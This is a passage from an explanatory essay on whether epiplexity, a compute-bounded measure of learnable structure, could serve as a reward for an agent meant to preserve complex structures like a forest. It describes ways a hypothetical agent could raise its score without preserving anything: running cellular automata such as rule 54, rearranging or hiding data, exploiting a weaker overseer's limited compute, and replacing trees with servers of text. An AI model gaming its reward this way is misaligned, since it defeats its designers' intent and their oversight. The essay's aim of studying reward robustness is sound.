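The reward is the number of bits saved in the shortest program when the time limit rises from t to T. With t at a billion steps and T at a quadrillion, the reward would be low for noise, which has no short program under either limit. It would also be low for a fast fractal, whose short program finishes within both limits.

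A hash chain's running time can be set to fall between the limits. Running the wide chain described earlier, with a 20,480-bit state and 5,000 bits of instructions, for a trillion steps takes less than six minutes on a processor that performs three billion steps a second. If the chain has no shortcut, a program has to store the final state under the shorter limit but can compute it under the longer one. Subtracting the instructions and the step count from the state, as before, gives a reward of about 15,400 bits.

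The agent would get no reward for a three-year chain, because it exceeds both limits and so counts as noise under each. Likewise, if the forest's history takes more than a quadrillion steps to simulate, that history adds nothing to the reward, however deep the forest is. The reward therefore protects only structures that the designer has enough computing power to recompute.

Setting a time limit on sophistication fails more completely because, as Finzi and colleagues show, a universal computer can then serve as the model for every string. The computer needs only a timer that stops it after t steps and prints a zero if it has not finished, which ensures that it always halts. Given the shortest program that prints x within t steps as data, this model prints x, and the combined length of model and data is only a constant more than Kᵗ(x). Since the same small model works for every string, the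 sophistication of every string is at most a constant.

### Epiplexity

Epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), which Finzi and colleagues introduced in January 2026, measures how much structure an observer with limited computing time can learn from data. Buckley's image score adds up activity inside a trained network, whereas epiplexity measures how much information a model must contain to predict the data well.

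The definition applies to a random source of data X instead of a single object. Consider every program P that can both produce samples and calculate their probabilities within T steps. The best one, P*, minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the data. The second term is the number of bits needed to specify the actual data once the program is known. Epiplexity is the length of P*, and time-bounded entropy is the second term for P*, the part that still looks random to this observer.

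Sophistication is useless for protecting a forest because a short program that simulated physics might explain the forest completely. Epiplexity avoids this problem by limiting computing time. No real observer could run the simulation, so they need a longer description with facts about trunks, leaves and shadows. Finzi and colleagues therefore argue that natural data should count as having high epiplexity for all practical purposes.

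Pseudorandom noise has low epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for an observer limited to polynomial time, the output of a secure generator has nearly maximal entropy and an epiplexity of at most a constant plus nε. Here n is the output's length and ε bounds the small advantage any efficient test can have in distinguishing the output from random bits. An agent could not raise its score by displaying the output of a hash chain. If it used that output to seed a program that draws landscapes, an observer could learn how the program works but would see the seeds as random. Landscapes seeded by a chain that took three years to compute should therefore score no higher than landscapes seeded by a fast generator.

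Proofs that something has high epiplexity are much weaker. Finzi and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as a multiple of log n. For a million bits, log₂ n is about 20. They acknowledge that this bound is far below what networks seem to learn from natural data.

### Estimating epiplexity from a training run

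Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The network's loss is the number of bits it needs to encode the next piece of data, and it falls as the network learns. If Zᵢ is the training example at step i, Pᵢ the network just before it sees that example and P_M the finished network, the estimate is

Σ ( log₂ 1/Pᵢ(Zᵢ) − log₂ 1/P_M(Zᵢ) )

On a graph of loss against training data, the estimate is the area between the curve and its final level. Suppose the loss falls in a straight line from 5 to 3 bits per symbol over a million symbols and then stays there. The area is half of 2 × 1,000,000, so the estimate is a million bits. The area is small for noise, because the loss never falls, and for simple patterns, because it falls almost at once.

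This method, called prequential coding, relies on a heuristic argument and usually overestimates. A more rigorous method, requential coding, trains a student network on examples generated by a teacher network and adds up the differences between their predictions, but it typically takes two to ten times as long. The two methods mostly rank data in the same order, though Finzi and colleagues say this is not guaranteed.

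Both methods need a series of training runs to find the network size and amount of training that give the shortest description. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither naturally provides a differentiable signal that takes little compute for each batch of training data. A reward for an agent need not be differentiable, but it must take little compute, because the agent may need millions of scores.

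*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) uses the prequential estimate to compare data that models generate for their own training. It interprets the result as the effort a model puts into learning the data. Effort fairly describes the area under the curve, but an agent can increase that area without preserving anything.

### Cellular automata that score high

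Finzi and colleagues tested three of the 256 elementary cellular automaton rules. They ran each rule for 1,000 steps from a ring of 64 random cells to get past the opening phase, then trained networks of many sizes to predict the ring's state 48 steps later. The test data contained 100 million symbols.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic and easy to reverse | Low | Low |
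| 30 | Looks random | Maximal | Almost none |
| 54 | Patterns that move and collide | Medium | High |

The networks soon predicted rule 15 perfectly but made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, because they could learn how its moving patterns behave.

Rule 54 is as short as the other two, since eight bits specify any elementary rule. At five machine steps per cell, the full run of 1,048 steps takes about 335,000 machine steps. The agent would have to show both the starting row and the later one, 128 cells in all, so the run takes about 2,600 machine steps per displayed cell. A logical-depth reward with a threshold of a billion steps per bit would be zero for these panels, but a reward for epiplexity could be high.

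In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues compared two ways of predicting rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others worked in stages, writing out intermediate rows. Two, four or eight stages gave no advantage. Sixteen stages, each covering four steps, helped once the networks had enough computing power. Beyond that threshold, the total description became abruptly shorter and the epiplexity dropped, probably because the networks had learned to simulate the simple rule.

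The same panels can therefore score high with a weak overseer and low with a stronger one. An overseer could respond by using larger networks, but the agent could then run the automaton for more steps, each of which takes only 64 cell updates. The score would stay high only if the later rows still contained patterns that a network can learn.

Epiplexity may have no equivalent of the slow growth law. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how far a source's epiplexity can exceed the length of the program that generates it, even when the observer has more time than the generator, but they have not proved this. If they are right, a short, fast program can produce data with a great deal of epiplexity, which a defense against cheap substitutes has to prevent.

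An overseer could try giving the observer the programs of known substitutes. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) notes that the epiplexity of simulated market data can collapse once the learner has the simulator's code. But the observer must also have enough time to run the code, and the agent can choose a program the observer wasn't given. There are only 256 elementary rules, which look at three cells, but a rule that looks at five cells has 32 possible inputs, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, such rules.

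### Raising the score with the same data

Rearranging data can also raise its epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of chess games in two formats. One format listed the moves first and the final position last, so a network could work out the position by following the moves. The other listed the position first, so a network had to infer the moves that led to it. With enough computing power, the second format gave higher epiplexity, although it contained the same games. The networks trained on it were also better at judging new positions, so the extra structure was useful. But rearranging the display of the forest would raise the agent's reward without adding any trees.

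Hiding data can have the same effect. In another test, networks were given a row of 32 cells with up to five hidden, and had to predict the row after four steps of rule 30. Their behaviour was consistent with trying every combination of values for the hidden cells, of which there are 32 when five are hidden. The measured epiplexity rose as more cells were hidden. An agent might therefore gain by covering part of a panel.

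Finzi and colleagues measured the epiplexity of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures with the same computing budget. Text had the most and pictures the least. More than 99% of the information in the pictures counted as random, mainly because exact pixel values are hard to predict. The researchers' formula for unlimited computing power, with constants they fitted to published results, gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits of epiplexity for a trillion symbols of text, about eighteen times the 5 × 10⁹ bits it gives for a trillion symbols from 32-by-32-pixel images.

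Converting images into a smaller set of learned symbols before scoring them raises their epiplexity considerably, so a forest's score depends on how the designer represents it. If the agent could choose what to store and all symbols counted equally, it would score higher by filling the valley with servers full of text than by keeping the trees.
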